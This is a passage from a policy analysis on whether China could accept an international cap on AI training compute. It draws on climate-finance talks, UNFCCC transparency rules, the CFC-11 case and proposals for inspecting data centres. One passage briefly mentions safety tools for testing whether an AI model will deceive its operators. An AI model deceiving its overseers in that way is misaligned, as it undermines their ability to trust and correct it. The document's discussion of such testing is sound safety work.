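Hosted computing would be easier to withdraw than chips. Chinese companies could rent capacity in a third country, where the operator could see how much computing each customer used and cut off a run that approached the ceiling. The November rule blocked much of this access, but Washington could offer licences to data centres that accepted treaty inspections. Beijing has allowed Chinese companies to use American chips abroad while restricting imports, which suggests that it might tolerate such an arrangement. The arrangement would still leave Chinese developers dependent on a service that a foreign government could end, so it is unlikely to be enough on its own.

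Access to American models might interest Beijing more, at least for cyber defence. Lee writes that Chinese officials first dismissed Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, as hype or a pretext for restricting China's access to it. They later worried that American companies would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telecoms and infrastructure remained vulnerable. In the same DigiChina collection, Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, suggests that Washington consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses.

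This offer would answer a documented Chinese concern, though China has not said it would accept a compute cap in return. The main risk is that the same model can also find weaknesses to attack. Chinese developers could also copy some of its abilities by training on its answers. CSIS notes that three major American developers have reported such attempts. Sharing warnings and software fixes instead of the model would avoid both problems, but China would then rely on American companies to decide which weaknesses to look for.

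Safety tools, such as methods for testing whether a model will deceive its operators, are safer to share but offer little bargaining leverage. The United States would benefit if Chinese developers used them, because an uncontrolled Chinese system could harm Americans too. It therefore has reason to provide them whether or not China accepts a limit, so Beijing would have little reason to accept one in return.

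### China can withhold technology too

The climate convention assumed that technology would flow from rich countries to developing ones, but China no longer fits that assumption. On 16 October 2026 it published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) cites Chinese analysts who said the country had gone from relying on imported technology to both importing and exporting it.

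The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, government or critical infrastructure. It would also restrict exports of some designs for stacked AI chips. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry's stated reasons include preventing the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves. The ministry denied that it was targeting any country.

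For now, the exemptions limit how much pressure China can apply. Foreigners may still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, and the controls do not cover technology that is already public. The ministry also plans to simplify licensing for open-source exports. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). But AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials had also discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

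The draft weakens any claim by China to receive technology simply because China is a developing country. China opposed technology monopolies in its 2023 initiative, and poorer members of a compute treaty could cite that position when asking for Chinese models or chip designs. The controls also give Beijing something to trade. Each country could promise to license certain technologies to the other while both obeyed the cap, and either could suspend its licences if the other broke it. China might accept such terms more readily than aid with conditions, because it would be bargaining as an equal. Neither government has proposed this exchange, so this is an inference.

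## Deciding whether China must pay others

Under a compute treaty, China could be asked to pay as well as to receive. Members would have to fund inspections, and poorer members would probably want help using AI in return for accepting limits on it. China has given climate money to other developing countries for years while refusing any obligation to do so. At the 2024 climate talks, governments agreed on wording that let it keep giving on those terms.

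### Who owes climate finance

The convention's negotiators required only the Annex II countries to pay. They exempted the former communist states in Annex I, whose economies were in turmoil in 1992, and every developing country, including China.

Article 9 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* kept that duty and added a softer provision for other countries. Developed countries "shall provide financial resources" to developing ones, continuing "their existing obligations under the Convention". The agreement does not define developed countries, so this reference to the convention is the best guide to who must pay, and China had no such obligation under the convention.

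| Task | Developed countries | Other countries that give support |
|---|---|---|
| Provide money (Articles 9.1 and 9.2) | "Shall" | "Encouraged", voluntarily |
| Forecast future support every two years (9.5) | "Shall" | "Encouraged", voluntarily |
| Report support already given (13.9) | "Shall" | "Should" |

Neither treaty sets an amount. In 2009 developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020, counting public money and the private investment it attracted. They first reached that total in 2022.

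### The bargain in Baku

Governments had to agree on a new climate finance goal at the Baku conference in November 2024. The European Union and the United States wanted more countries to contribute, especially China and the Gulf states. Van Schaik and colleagues explain that European governments were finding it harder to justify climate spending to voters while China had no obligation to contribute. Switzerland proposed that the ten largest emitters contribute if their income per person exceeded $22,000, adjusted for local prices. China's income per person was close to that threshold.

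S&P Global's *COP29* (2024) reports that Zhao Yingmin, the head of China's delegation, said China would make only voluntary contributions and would keep to the 1992 definitions of developed and developing countries. He added that climate finance was "not charity, not a gift" but a duty for developed countries. Eco-Business' *Will China assume more responsibility for global climate finance?* reports that China had also joined Brazil, South Africa and India in a statement expressing "serious concern" about proposals to widen the group of contributors.

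But China had also made a concession. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the conference that China had "provided and mobilised" more than 177 billion yuan, about $24.5 billion, for other developing countries since 2016. Chinese officials had previously called such spending South-South cooperation. Kate Logan of the Asia Society, cited in Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 14 November 2024* (2024), said this was the first time China had used the language of climate finance.

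Late in the conference, negotiators were still choosing between two incompatible options, which the UNFCCC's *Streamlined compilation of proposals serving as transition to Presidency draft decision text* (2024) set out. Under the first, developed countries would pay the whole sum, dividing it among themselves according to their historical emissions and GDP per person, and voluntary contributions from developing countries would not count. The second would have included "other countries with the economic capacity to contribute" and required every contributor to report. The draft does not attribute either option, but the second closely matches what the EU and the United States wanted.

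The parties took something from each in their final decision, the UNFCCC's *New collective quantified goal on climate finance*. They set a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, "with developed country Parties taking the lead", and encouraged developing countries to contribute voluntarily. They affirmed in paragraph 10 that none of this "affects any Party's development or recipient status".

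They also recognised that governments might voluntarily count all climate finance from multilateral development banks, such as the World Bank. Earlier totals had usually included only the part attributed to developed countries. Dialogue Earth's *Will China lead on global climate finance within a shifting world order?* (2025) puts China's contributions through these banks at around $500 million a year from 2013 to 2016 and nearly $4 billion in 2022. Counting this money brought Chinese contributions into the goal without requiring China to pay anything new. It also made the goal easier for developed countries to reach, and India was among the critics.

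China wanted this deal to pass. When word spread that India might block it, Chinese negotiators went from group to group to prevent a collapse, and they applauded when the conference adopted it. The poorest countries had less reason to be pleased. Developing countries had asked for as much as $1.3 trillion a year from developed countries, but the parties only called on "all actors" to reach that figure.

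### Belém and Antalya

Governments kept the existing bargain at Belém in November 2025. Their decision, printed in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2026), repeats that developed countries "shall" provide money and that others are "encouraged" to do so. They also set up a two-year work programme on climate finance, which covers the duty in Article 9.1 "in the context of Article 9 as a whole", so both that duty and voluntary support from other countries remain under discussion.

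The Azerbaijani and Brazilian presidencies of the talks presented a separate plan at Belém for reaching $1.3 trillion. Dialogue Earth's *What is China's contribution to climate finance?* reports that the plan assigned $40 billion a year to cooperation between developing countries. China would presumably have to provide much of that, but the plan is not binding.

The Antalya conference of November 2026 ended without agreement on its main text. The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed pact, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Governments also did not decide on a proposed $120 billion target for adapting to climate change.

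Bangladesh's environment minister, Abdul Awal Mintoo, had hoped to make payment compulsory for the rich countries responsible for emissions. He complained in Xinhua's *COP31 delegates call for urgent climate finance, justice for developing nations* (2026) that the $300 billion "was not obligatory on anybody". His complaint is fair even for the countries with a legal duty, because the Baku decision gives none of them an individual share. Chinese experts quoted in Deng's *COP31 draft sidesteps fossil fuels as climate finance divides persist* (2026) warned against attempts to shift climate responsibilities. China's legal position was therefore the same after Antalya as after Baku.

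### How much China gives

*A work in progress* (Liu, Cao and Kamninga, 2025), written for the think tanks E3G and ODI Global, gives the most detailed independent estimate. It puts China's average contribution at $3.02 billion a year from 2015 to 2021, which made China the sixth-largest contributor, ahead of Italy, Canada and other countries with a legal duty to pay.

| Count | Period | Average per year | What it covers |
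|---|---|---|---|
| China's announcement in Baku | From 2016 | About $3.1 billion, if it ends in 2023 | "Project funds" provided and mobilised, with no breakdown |
| Liu and colleagues | 2015–2021 | $3.02 billion | Climate-related projects abroad and money through multilateral institutions |
| World Resources Institute | 2013–2022 | Close to $4.5 billion | Finance counted by the method used for developed countries |

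The first two figures nearly match, but this may be a coincidence. Liu and colleagues left the Chinese figure out of their comparison of government funding because it presumably includes private money, which nobody outside the government can separate from public money. They built their own estimate from AidData's records of Chinese projects and OECD data on multilateral institutions. They warn that these two sources use different methods.

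The estimates also depend on which years they cover. China's direct climate finance peaked between 2015 and 2018 and then declined, while its contributions through development banks rose. The third estimate, which one of its authors describes in China Daily, includes 2022, when the bank contributions were especially large.

Another difficulty is that the usual method treats loans and grants alike, so a $100 million loan at market rates counts as much as a $100 million grant. The World Resources Institute (WRI) adopted this method so that readers could compare China with developed countries. If governments counted only the part of a loan that amounts to a grant, the market-rate loan would count as nothing. China's total would probably fall sharply, because much of its support comes from banks, though some developed countries' totals would fall too.

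China's record on grants is much weaker. In 2015 it announced a South-South Climate Cooperation Fund of 20 billion yuan, but by late 2023 officials reported allocating only about 1.2 billion, or 6 per cent. A Chinese envoy had put the figure at 2 billion the year before, which Liu and colleagues assume was a mistake. They found about twelve government bodies involved in this work and no complete public account of their spending.

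Counting private investment would give a far larger figure. Researchers cited by Dialogue Earth found that Chinese companies had committed at least $227 billion to green factories abroad since 2011. But those companies invest mainly for profit, so their spending is poor evidence of what the Chinese government would pay under a treaty.

### Does China pay but refuse to owe?

The climate talks broadly support the view that China will pay as long as it has no legal duty to do so, but this view overstates both China's willingness to pay and its resistance to obligations.

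China has been more selective about where it gives than some other voluntary donors. South Korea and Mexico, which also have no duty to pay, have given money to the Green Climate Fund, the UN's main fund for climate projects. China has not contributed to it directly, though a Chinese government centre won $100 million from it for a project in 2022, according to van Schaik and colleagues. China gives modest sums to an older fund, the Global Environment Facility, but sends most of its money through channels that it controls or partly owns, where it has more say over the spending.

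China has also avoided commitments on reporting. In its first transparency report under the Paris Agreement, it accused developed countries of playing down their obligations but left out its own 177 billion yuan. It repeated that total in its 2025 climate pledge, again without a breakdown.

The strongest counter-evidence comes from outside the climate talks, where China accepts binding duties to pay. It owes about 20 per cent of the UN's regular budget, second only to the United States at 22 per cent. The UN calculates each member's share mainly from national income, with reductions for countries with low income per person, so China's duty to pay doesn't depend on being classified as a developed country. China also took on capital obligations in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it is the largest shareholder and has the most votes.

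China therefore seems to object less to owing money than to owing it as a developed country. It agrees to pay when every member pays under the same rules and payment brings influence. The Annex II duty meets neither condition, because it applies only to a list of rich countries and treats their payments as a debt to other countries.

A legal duty to provide climate finance is also weaker than the argument in Baku implied. The United States had one, but President Trump cancelled its climate finance in 2025 and withdrew from the Paris Agreement. The same duty would not have guaranteed that China paid.

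### Funding AI in poorer countries

Proposals to fund AI in developing countries have so far relied on voluntary payments. In 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global fund to give poorer countries computing power, data and training. That September governments asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity. He has since called for a fund of about $3 billion. Voluntary payments suit China because governments don't have to decide which countries owe money.

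China's reported offers through its own channels are mostly in kind. They include the 5,000 training places and the regional cooperation centres that Xi announced in July 2026, when China launched its World AI Cooperation Organization. If each training place cost $10,000, an illustrative figure, all 5,000 would cost $50 million, less than 2 per cent of Guterres's proposed fund. China's open-weight models may be worth far more to poorer countries, but their value is hard to measure in dollars.

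These offers let China choose the recipients and present itself as a leader of the developing world. Beijing would presumably rather keep giving this way than pay a fixed sum into a fund that others manage. It has not stated a position on financing a compute agreement.

### Separating dues from gifts

A compute agreement should separate the costs of running the treaty from aid to poorer countries. Each member should owe a fixed share of the operating budget, because if inspections relied on voluntary contributions, a missed payment could leave a data centre unchecked. China's record at the UN suggests it could accept this if the formula for setting shares made no reference to development status.

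The choice of formula would still matter a great deal. Suppose the inspections cost $500 million a year:

| Way of dividing the budget | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Equal halves for the two leading powers | $250 million | $250 million |
| UN budget shares | $110 million | $100 million |
| Share of the world's frontier AI chips | About $375 million | About $28 million |

*Other members would pay the remainder in the second and third rows. The chip shares are the estimates used earlier for dividing compute.*

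China would pay least under a formula based on chips, but it might accept a larger bill in exchange for equal control, such as the veto that Scher and colleagues propose giving it. UN shares are probably the easiest starting point, because both countries have already accepted them and nobody would have to count chips before sending the first bill.

To help poorer members, the treaty could follow the Baku model by encouraging every member to contribute voluntarily and stating that contributing does not change a member's development status. China's support would then count without the treaty having to settle whether China is a developing country. The United States would lose little by agreeing, as long as the training ceiling and the budget formula did not depend on development status.

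The treaty should not copy the Baku text exactly, because that text also protects each country's status as a recipient. It should limit help to members with few AI chips and low incomes, which would exclude China without reclassifying it. A contribution should count only after the member publishes a breakdown that lists loans, grants and training separately. No contribution should raise a member's compute limit.

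## Agreeing how compliance is checked

Under measurement, reporting and verification (MRV) rules, countries count and disclose their performance and others check it. China has accepted numerical limits on ozone-depleting chemicals and set its own climate targets, but it has been more cautious about letting foreigners check its figures. A compute cap would need stronger checks than a climate pledge, because one hidden training run could defeat it.

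### The quarrel at Copenhagen

In Bali in 2007, governments agreed to negotiate over climate actions by developing countries, supported by foreign money and technology, "in a measurable, reportable and verifiable manner". China took this to mean that outsiders could verify only the actions they helped pay for. It was funding its 2009 carbon-intensity pledge itself, so it argued that its own authorities should check the results. The United States wanted international review of every major economy's actions, whoever paid for them.

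On 17 December 2009, during the Copenhagen conference, US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton offered to help raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020 if all major economies accepted transparency. According to *How China Stiffed the World in Copenhagen*, an opinion piece from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, this isolated China because poorer countries would blame it if the money did not arrive. Chinese officials replied that the demand violated China's sovereignty. The piece is hostile to China, but Dialogue Earth also reported that many developing countries, China above all, were wary of intrusive monitoring of their industries.

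President Obama addressed the objection the next day, saying that the measures "need not be intrusive, or infringe upon sovereignty", but that an agreement without accountability would be "empty words on a page" (Cooper and Broder, 2009, *Obama Presses China for Accountability on Climate*). Premier Wen Jiabao sent a vice-minister in his place to a meeting of some twenty leaders. According to Dialogue Earth's *When China said no*, Western newspapers attributed his absence to anger at the American demand.

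Obama and Wen settled the wording that evening with the leaders of Brazil, India and South Africa. The resulting Copenhagen Accord required international verification of actions paid for with foreign support. Developing countries would check all other actions themselves and report every two years. Other governments could respond only through "international consultations and analysis". The World Resources Institute notes that the guidelines for this process had to respect national sovereignty.

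The United States thus got regular reports that it could ask questions about, and China kept foreign verifiers away from the actions it funded itself. The conference did not formally adopt the accord, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009), but the parties wrote the compromise into a formal decision a year later in Cancún.

### What consultations and analysis could ask

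The Cancún decision required the process to be "non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of national sovereignty". Technical experts first analysed a country's report, and other governments then questioned its officials. The experts could ask how China had calculated a figure, which data were missing and what help it needed to improve its data.

The experts could not discuss whether China's policies were appropriate. They also sent their draft to China for comment and finalised it in consultation with Chinese officials, according to the UNFCCC's summary of the first analysis. The process did not let them inspect power stations or penalise governments for poor data.

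Developing countries' first biennial update reports were due in December 2014, but China filed its report on 12 January 2017, according to the UNFCCC's *Technical analysis of the first biennial update report of China*. The delay did not clearly break the rules, because the deadline depended on each country's capabilities and the support it received. China said its funding had arrived only in 2015. Experts examined the report in Bonn during one week in May 2017.

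Even this mild process coincided with faster reporting. *Introduction of Chinese First BTR and Expert Review*, a presentation by Gao, Ma and colleagues from two Chinese government research institutes, lists the country's submissions. China published its 1994 emissions in 2004 and its 2005 emissions in 2012. Once it began filing the two-yearly reports, the delay fell to about five years.

### One rulebook, with exceptions countries choose

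Until the Paris Agreement, developed and developing countries reported under separate systems. Article 13 brought them into one "enhanced transparency framework", and governments adopted the detailed rules in Katowice, Poland, in December 2018. Each country reports on its emissions and its progress towards its own pledge, then answers questions from expert reviewers and later from other governments. The rules required China to file its first report by the end of 2024 and another every two years (Initiative for Climate Action Transparency, 2021).

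The rules still differentiate between countries, but only on certain listed requirements. A developing country may meet a lower standard on these if it needs the "flexibility" because of limited capacity. The country decides whether it qualifies. It must name the requirement, explain what prevents it from complying and estimate when it will improve, but the reviewers may not question whether it lacks the capacity.

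Article 13 of the Paris Agreement keeps the Cancún promise of a process that is non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of sovereignty. If a country fails to file a required report, a committee can take up the case but cannot impose a penalty. China therefore accepted the same reporting system as developed countries, but it could grant itself exceptions and would not be punished for poor performance.

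### China's first transparency report

China met the deadline by filing at the end of 2024, according to Xinhua's *China submits documents on tackling climate change to UN* (2025). Gao and colleagues report that 32 ministries and departments and more than 300 experts took part in the work. The Global Environment Facility gave China a $250,000 grant for the report, so donors were still paying for some of China's reporting.

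In its *First Biennial Transparency Report on Climate Change* (2024), the Chinese Government put the country's carbon dioxide emissions from fuel and industry at 11.62 billion tonnes in 2021. It also raised its estimate of net greenhouse gas emissions in 2005, the base year for its intensity target, by 433 million tonnes (6 per cent) and explained the change sector by sector.

China used the flexibility extensively. It listed eight points on which the inventory rules let a developing country do less, and marked only one as unused. It also used flexibility for its projections and for the form of the expert review.

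| Subject | Standard rule | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered | Every year from 1990 | 2020 and 2021, plus 2005 |
| Most recent year | At most two years before filing | Three years before filing |
| Gases | Seven | Six, without nitrogen trifluoride, which chipmakers use |
| Uncertainty | Estimates for levels and trends | No numerical estimate for trends |
| Quality control | A written plan | Checks, but no plan yet |
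| Projections of future emissions | Required | None |
| Review of the first report | Experts visit the country | Experts worked without a visit |

China blamed most of these gaps on missing or late statistics. It had to estimate when its reporting would improve, but it described plans without giving any dates. Some of its explanations are plausible, since 35 years of land-use data is hard to reconstruct. The lack of projections is harder to excuse. The government says it has no official model, but Chinese universities regularly publish their own projections.

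The flexibility to choose the type of review matters most for a compute treaty, because China used it to avoid a visit from reviewers. Seven experts, from Russia, Norway, Japan, El Salvador, Brazil, Cuba and Türkiye, reviewed China's report over a week in September 2025, according to Gao and colleagues. China received more than 80 written questions, many asking it to explain methods or missing information.

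The UNFCCC's *A compilation of questions to – and answers by – China* (2026) records what other governments asked China in 2026 and how it replied. Japan and the European Union both asked why the newest figures were three years old, and China gave them nearly the same answer. New Zealand asked about projections, and China replied that its second report would not contain any either.

Canada's question about carbon intensity shows the limits of the process. China had widened the range of emissions it counts, and Myllyvirta suspected that a change of this kind had made its results for 2021 to 2025 look better than they were. China replied by listing the industrial processes it had added and said the wider coverage was in line with the Paris Agreement. It did not say what the old method would have shown, and Canada could not make it recalculate.

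### How outsiders found the CFC-11

The ozone treaty is a harder test, because scientists found a violation that China had not reported. The 2010 deadline for CFCs covered CFC-11, which manufacturers once used to blow bubbles into insulating foam. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, but those emissions should decline.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in Nature that annual world emissions of CFC-11 had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent. The amount in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. They concluded that somebody had probably started making the gas again. Their measurements suggested that the new emissions came from eastern Asia, but not which country.

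That July EIA UK reported that eighteen companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 in foam. In May 2019 a second study in Nature, led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol, located much of the source. His team combined frequent air measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with computer models of the winds that had carried the gas there.

They found that eastern mainland China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000. The increase came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces and accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Nobody could trace the rest, because too few stations monitor other parts of the world closely.

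China had already begun to investigate. It inspected more than a thousand companies in 2018 but reported seizing only tens of tonnes of CFC-11, and officials doubted that illegal production could be as large as the scientists' figures implied. China nonetheless posted supervisors at plants that make carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and began expanding its testing and air monitoring. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province sentenced the head of a foam company to ten months in prison for using the gas.

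Emissions then fell quickly. Two further studies in Nature in 2021 found that eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in 2019, some 10,000 less than its yearly average in 2014–2017, and that world emissions dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. Emissions of related chemicals in eastern China had declined a year or two before those of CFC-11, so production may have started to fall before Montzka's team published, perhaps because of China's wider crackdown on polluting factories. Exposure of the emissions probably helped to keep production down.

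The treaty's reporting system had missed the violation because it relies on figures from governments. China told Canada in 2026 that it tracks such chemicals mainly through an annual survey of producers, and an illegal producer has no reason to answer truthfully. The foreign stations could gather evidence without China's permission, and that evidence was hard to dismiss.

China has been slower to accept air measurements as a check on its greenhouse gas figures. Its experts told Canada they had compared the two, but that the atmospheric estimates were still too uncertain for official use. The objection is reasonable for carbon dioxide, because plants and soils also absorb and release it. CFC-11 has no natural source, so it was unusually easy to check from outside.

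### What the compute proposals would require

Computing releases no gas that other countries can measure, so the published compute proposals depend on much more access than China has given under either environmental treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the checks in eight of these proposals, including those by Scher, Miotti, Aguirre and Al Ramiah. The table shows their counts alongside the closest equivalent China has accepted on climate or ozone.

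| Check | Proposals that include it | Needs consent on site? | Closest thing China has accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chip locations | 7 of 8 | No visit, but the country must supply the data | Emissions inventories and yearly ozone data |
| On-site inspectors | 7 of 8 | Yes | Audits of chemical plants that received ozone money |
| Inspections of suspected sites | 6 of 8 | Yes | Nothing comparable |
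| Tracking of chip production | 6 of 8 | Yes, at the factory | Reports on chemical production |
| Satellite surveillance | 6 of 8 | No | Foreign air measurements, which need no consent |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 5 of 8 | No visit, but the country must change its laws | Nothing comparable |

Audits of China's CFC plants are the best precedent for inspections. When the Multilateral Fund paid China to stop making CFCs, the World Bank arranged independent checks of the factories' output. China has therefore accepted some foreign visits to industrial sites. But it accepted these in return for money, and the auditors checked declared plants, with no right to search for secret ones.

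Scher and colleagues propose far more extensive checks. Each country would have 120 days to register every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Before any training run above 10^22 FLOP, it would have to give the treaty's technical staff access to the code and data. Data centres would accept continuous on-site checks, at first by inspectors with physical access to the chips.

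Climate reporting would be too slow for compute. If a country's computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, as worldwide chip sales have, it would increase by about a quarter between updates even under the 90-day rule. With figures three years old, like those in China's climate report, inspectors would see a total about one-sixteenth of the real one. In the CFC-11 case, about five years passed between the start of the rise and its discovery, whereas a developer can finish a large training run in weeks.

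Some checks could work without inspectors. Satellites can find large data centres, and chip suppliers outside China can report what they sell. Scher and colleagues propose that each country promise not to interfere with such monitoring, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their 1972 treaty on missile defences. These methods help locate chips but reveal much less about what the chips are doing.

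Better hardware could eventually provide more of that information from a distance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes chips that could confirm their own general location, which would spare a government some visits. But these chips would need better protection against tampering, and most of the methods reviewed in the paper require years of research. Until then, inspections can often substitute for the missing technology. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification will need at least some participation from the inspected countries.

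Ansari (2026) rates twenty hardware mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and similarly concludes that those a treaty most needs, such as meters built into chips, are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. A compute treaty signed soon would so have to rely on people inside data centres, but China avoided even a visit by climate reviewers.

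### Who could refuse an inspection

China has not publicly stated an official position on inspections under a compute cap. Judging from Copenhagen, it would object on sovereignty grounds, more strongly than it did over emissions, because inspectors could learn commercial and military secrets. Its other argument from 2009, that countries should be exempt from checks on what they fund themselves, would be weaker because self-funded data centres could still endanger others.

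Reciprocity might make inspections easier for Beijing to accept. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, Chinese inspectors would enter American data centres on the same terms as American inspectors entered Chinese ones. That would remove the suspicion that rich countries were supervising a developing one. But it could provoke as much resistance in the United States, where companies would have to show their training methods to officials from the country they regard as their main rival.

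The plan also allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres, in return for more automated checks. These exceptions depend on the sensitivity of the site rather than the country's development status. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the exceptions could damage the agreement if members thought them unfair.

The plan is weakest on inspections of suspected secret sites. The two-member Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. China might find that reassuring, but the United States could do little more than request an inspection there. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which China has joined, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. In a council of two, the equivalent would be to let either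 member order an inspection, within the limit of 20 per country per year that Scher and colleagues already propose.

### Has China's resistance eased?

China is more open about its emissions than it was in 2009. The delay in its figures has fallen from ten years to three, and it filed its latest report on time. It now helps train others too. In July, it ran a workshop in Wuhu with UN Climate Change for 27 experts from 24 developing countries (UN Climate Change, 2026). One explanation for this openness is that time and shared rules have made scrutiny less threatening. By the time of the workshop, 134 parties had filed reports under the common rules, so China could answer questions without appearing to submit to American supervision.

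A less flattering explanation is that China relaxed because the Paris rules cannot hurt it. China decides for itself which exceptions it needs, and nobody can punish it for a weak answer. Its conduct since 2024 fits this explanation well, since it answered everyone politely and used nearly every exception available.

The ozone treaty helps to separate the two. Its members can suspend some of a country's rights and privileges for breaking the rules, yet China joined and stayed in. So the lack of penalties cannot fully explain China's cooperation. But the members did not open proceedings against China over CFC-11, so nobody knows how it would react to an actual penalty. The plant audits also came with large payments, which a compute treaty might not offer.

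The first explanation seems right for reporting, which China has improved over two decades and under several sets of rules. There is much less evidence that China has changed its mind about physical access. It refused outside verification of its own actions in 2009, and in 2025 it chose a review without a visit. This suggests that China might agree fairly early to a register of data centres, but would accept resident inspectors only if it had equal rights over American sites and a large say in how inspections worked.

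A drafter can still use some of the Katowice method. For example, the treaty could give countries with weak statistics two extra months to register their smaller sites, if it named each exception and fixed its end date. Reviewers should be able to reject a country's claim that it lacks capacity. No exception should apply to inspectors' access or to the largest data centres, which a government can count easily.

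The treaty also needs a consequence for refusing inspectors access that applies even when no violation has been proven. Scher and colleagues propose requiring operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. A government could still protect a secret by turning inspectors away, but it would lose the use of the chips for as long as it did so.

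## Judging when China's domestic interests favour a commitment

In 2005 China rejected any limit on its emissions, and by 2014 it had announced a date for them to peak. Writers have attributed the change to fuel imports, smog, a slowing economy, the clean-energy industry, foreign criticism and diplomacy with the United States. Comparing dates helps rule out some of these explanations, because an interest that arose after a pledge cannot have caused it.

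### What came before the pledges

The change began with China's five-year plan for 2006 to 2010, which required a 20 per cent cut in the energy used per unit of GDP. Lai (2021), in *The evolution of China's climate change policy*, notes that emissions from fossil fuels had grown by 15.6 per cent a year between 2002 and 2005, and that the government wanted to restrain energy demand and secure its energy supplies. China's 2009 carbon-intensity pledge to other governments thus extended a policy it was already pursuing for domestic reasons.

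Dependence on imported fuel is a good reason for China to save energy, build wind farms and replace petrol cars, but not to give up coal, since China mines just over half of the world's output. This helps explain why China has expanded renewable energy and coal power together.

Smog became a political crisis too late to explain the 2009 pledge, but early enough to help explain the 2014 announcement. A few years after Copenhagen, only three of the 74 cities the central government monitored met its air standards, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Climate Challenge*. Chen Jiping, a former senior Communist Party official, said that pollution had become the leading cause of social unrest. In 2014 the World Bank and the Chinese government estimated that air pollution might cost the country up to $300 billion a year (Los Angeles Times' *China, U.S. relationship key in climate agreement*,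 2015). Huang writes in *China's New Rhetoric at COP21* that some policymakers used the crisis to press for climate measures.

A government can reduce air pollution without cutting much carbon dioxide. In December 2015, the month of Beijing's first red alert for smog, China's cabinet promised to cut pollution from coal-fired power plants by 60 per cent before 2020. Lelyveld (2015), in *China's Rise Clouds Climate Role*, reports that the same measures would cut carbon dioxide emissions by 180 million tonnes a year, only about 2 per cent of the national total.

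The slowdown in heavy industry fits the 2014 date better, and it made an emissions peak around 2030 much easier to promise. According to Lai, growth in energy use fell from 6.4 per cent a year in 2005–2012 to 2.3 per cent in 2012–2015. A month before the announcement with Obama, the Carnegie Endowment (2014) wrote that Beijing had become comfortable with much lower economic growth and saw cutting smog and cutting carbon as complementary.

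Foreign blame for the failure at Copenhagen came after the 2009 pledge. It may have contributed to China's 2011 offer to accept a legally binding agreement if developing countries were treated differently. But a Chinese government think tank blamed a rich-country "conspiracy to divide the developing world" in an internal paper, according to a Guardian report excerpted by China Digital Times. In 2013 China and its allies led a walkout from the Warsaw climate talks, even though foreign pressure was still strong.

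The deal with Washington determined when and how China announced its peaking date, but later pledges did not depend on it. China promised carbon neutrality in September 2020, when the United States was about to leave the Paris Agreement.

| Proposed cause | 2009 intensity pledge | 2014 peaking date | 2020 neutrality pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on imported fuel | Already strong | Already strong | Already strong |
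| Smog and protest | Crisis came later | At its height | Easing |
| Slower heavy industry | No, a stimulus was reviving it | Yes | Uncertain, with another stimulus under way |
| Solar, battery and electric-car firms | Small, and solar sold mostly abroad | Solar established, electric cars marginal | Large, but electric cars under 2% of those on the road |
| Blame after Copenhagen | Came later | Possible | Distant |
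| Deal with Washington | None | Concluded that month | None |

### Testing motives beyond the dates

Lai tested rival theories of China's climate policy over six periods from 1990 to 2021. For each period, he compared the policy with China's nationalist claims, foreign pressure, the security of its top leader and official concern about economic growth. He found that the leader's security and concern about growth explained most of the policy changes. New leaders took a hard line while they consolidated power, and a secure leader could make concessions unless growth was faltering.

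Lai usefully warns that timing depends on politics inside the Party, but his test is loose. With four possible causes to choose from, at least one will usually fit any of his six periods. He attributes the cooperation of 2015–2019 to Xi's secure position, even though concern about growth was very high, and the backsliding of 2020–2021 to concern about growth, even though Xi was still secure. He also classes 2012–2014 as uncompromising, yet Xi's joint climate announcement with Obama came in November 2014.

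Interviews can show more directly who influenced a decision. Shen (2016), in *The Role of Business in Driving and Shaping Renewable Energy Policies*, drew on 45 interviews, 15 of which dealt substantially with business influence. He found that wind companies repeatedly delayed the planning agency's attempts to cut the price paid for their electricity. The agency cut the price in January 2015, but by only half as much as it had first proposed, and it exempted projects in less windy areas.

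Schmitz (2017), in *Who Drives Climate-relevant Policies in the Rising Powers?*, found that most supporters of such policies cared less about the climate than about secure energy, competitive industries, jobs or future public revenue. Beijing would likewise find a compute cap easier to accept if it served the interests of people who were not worried about losing control of AI.

### An industry that grew after the pledges

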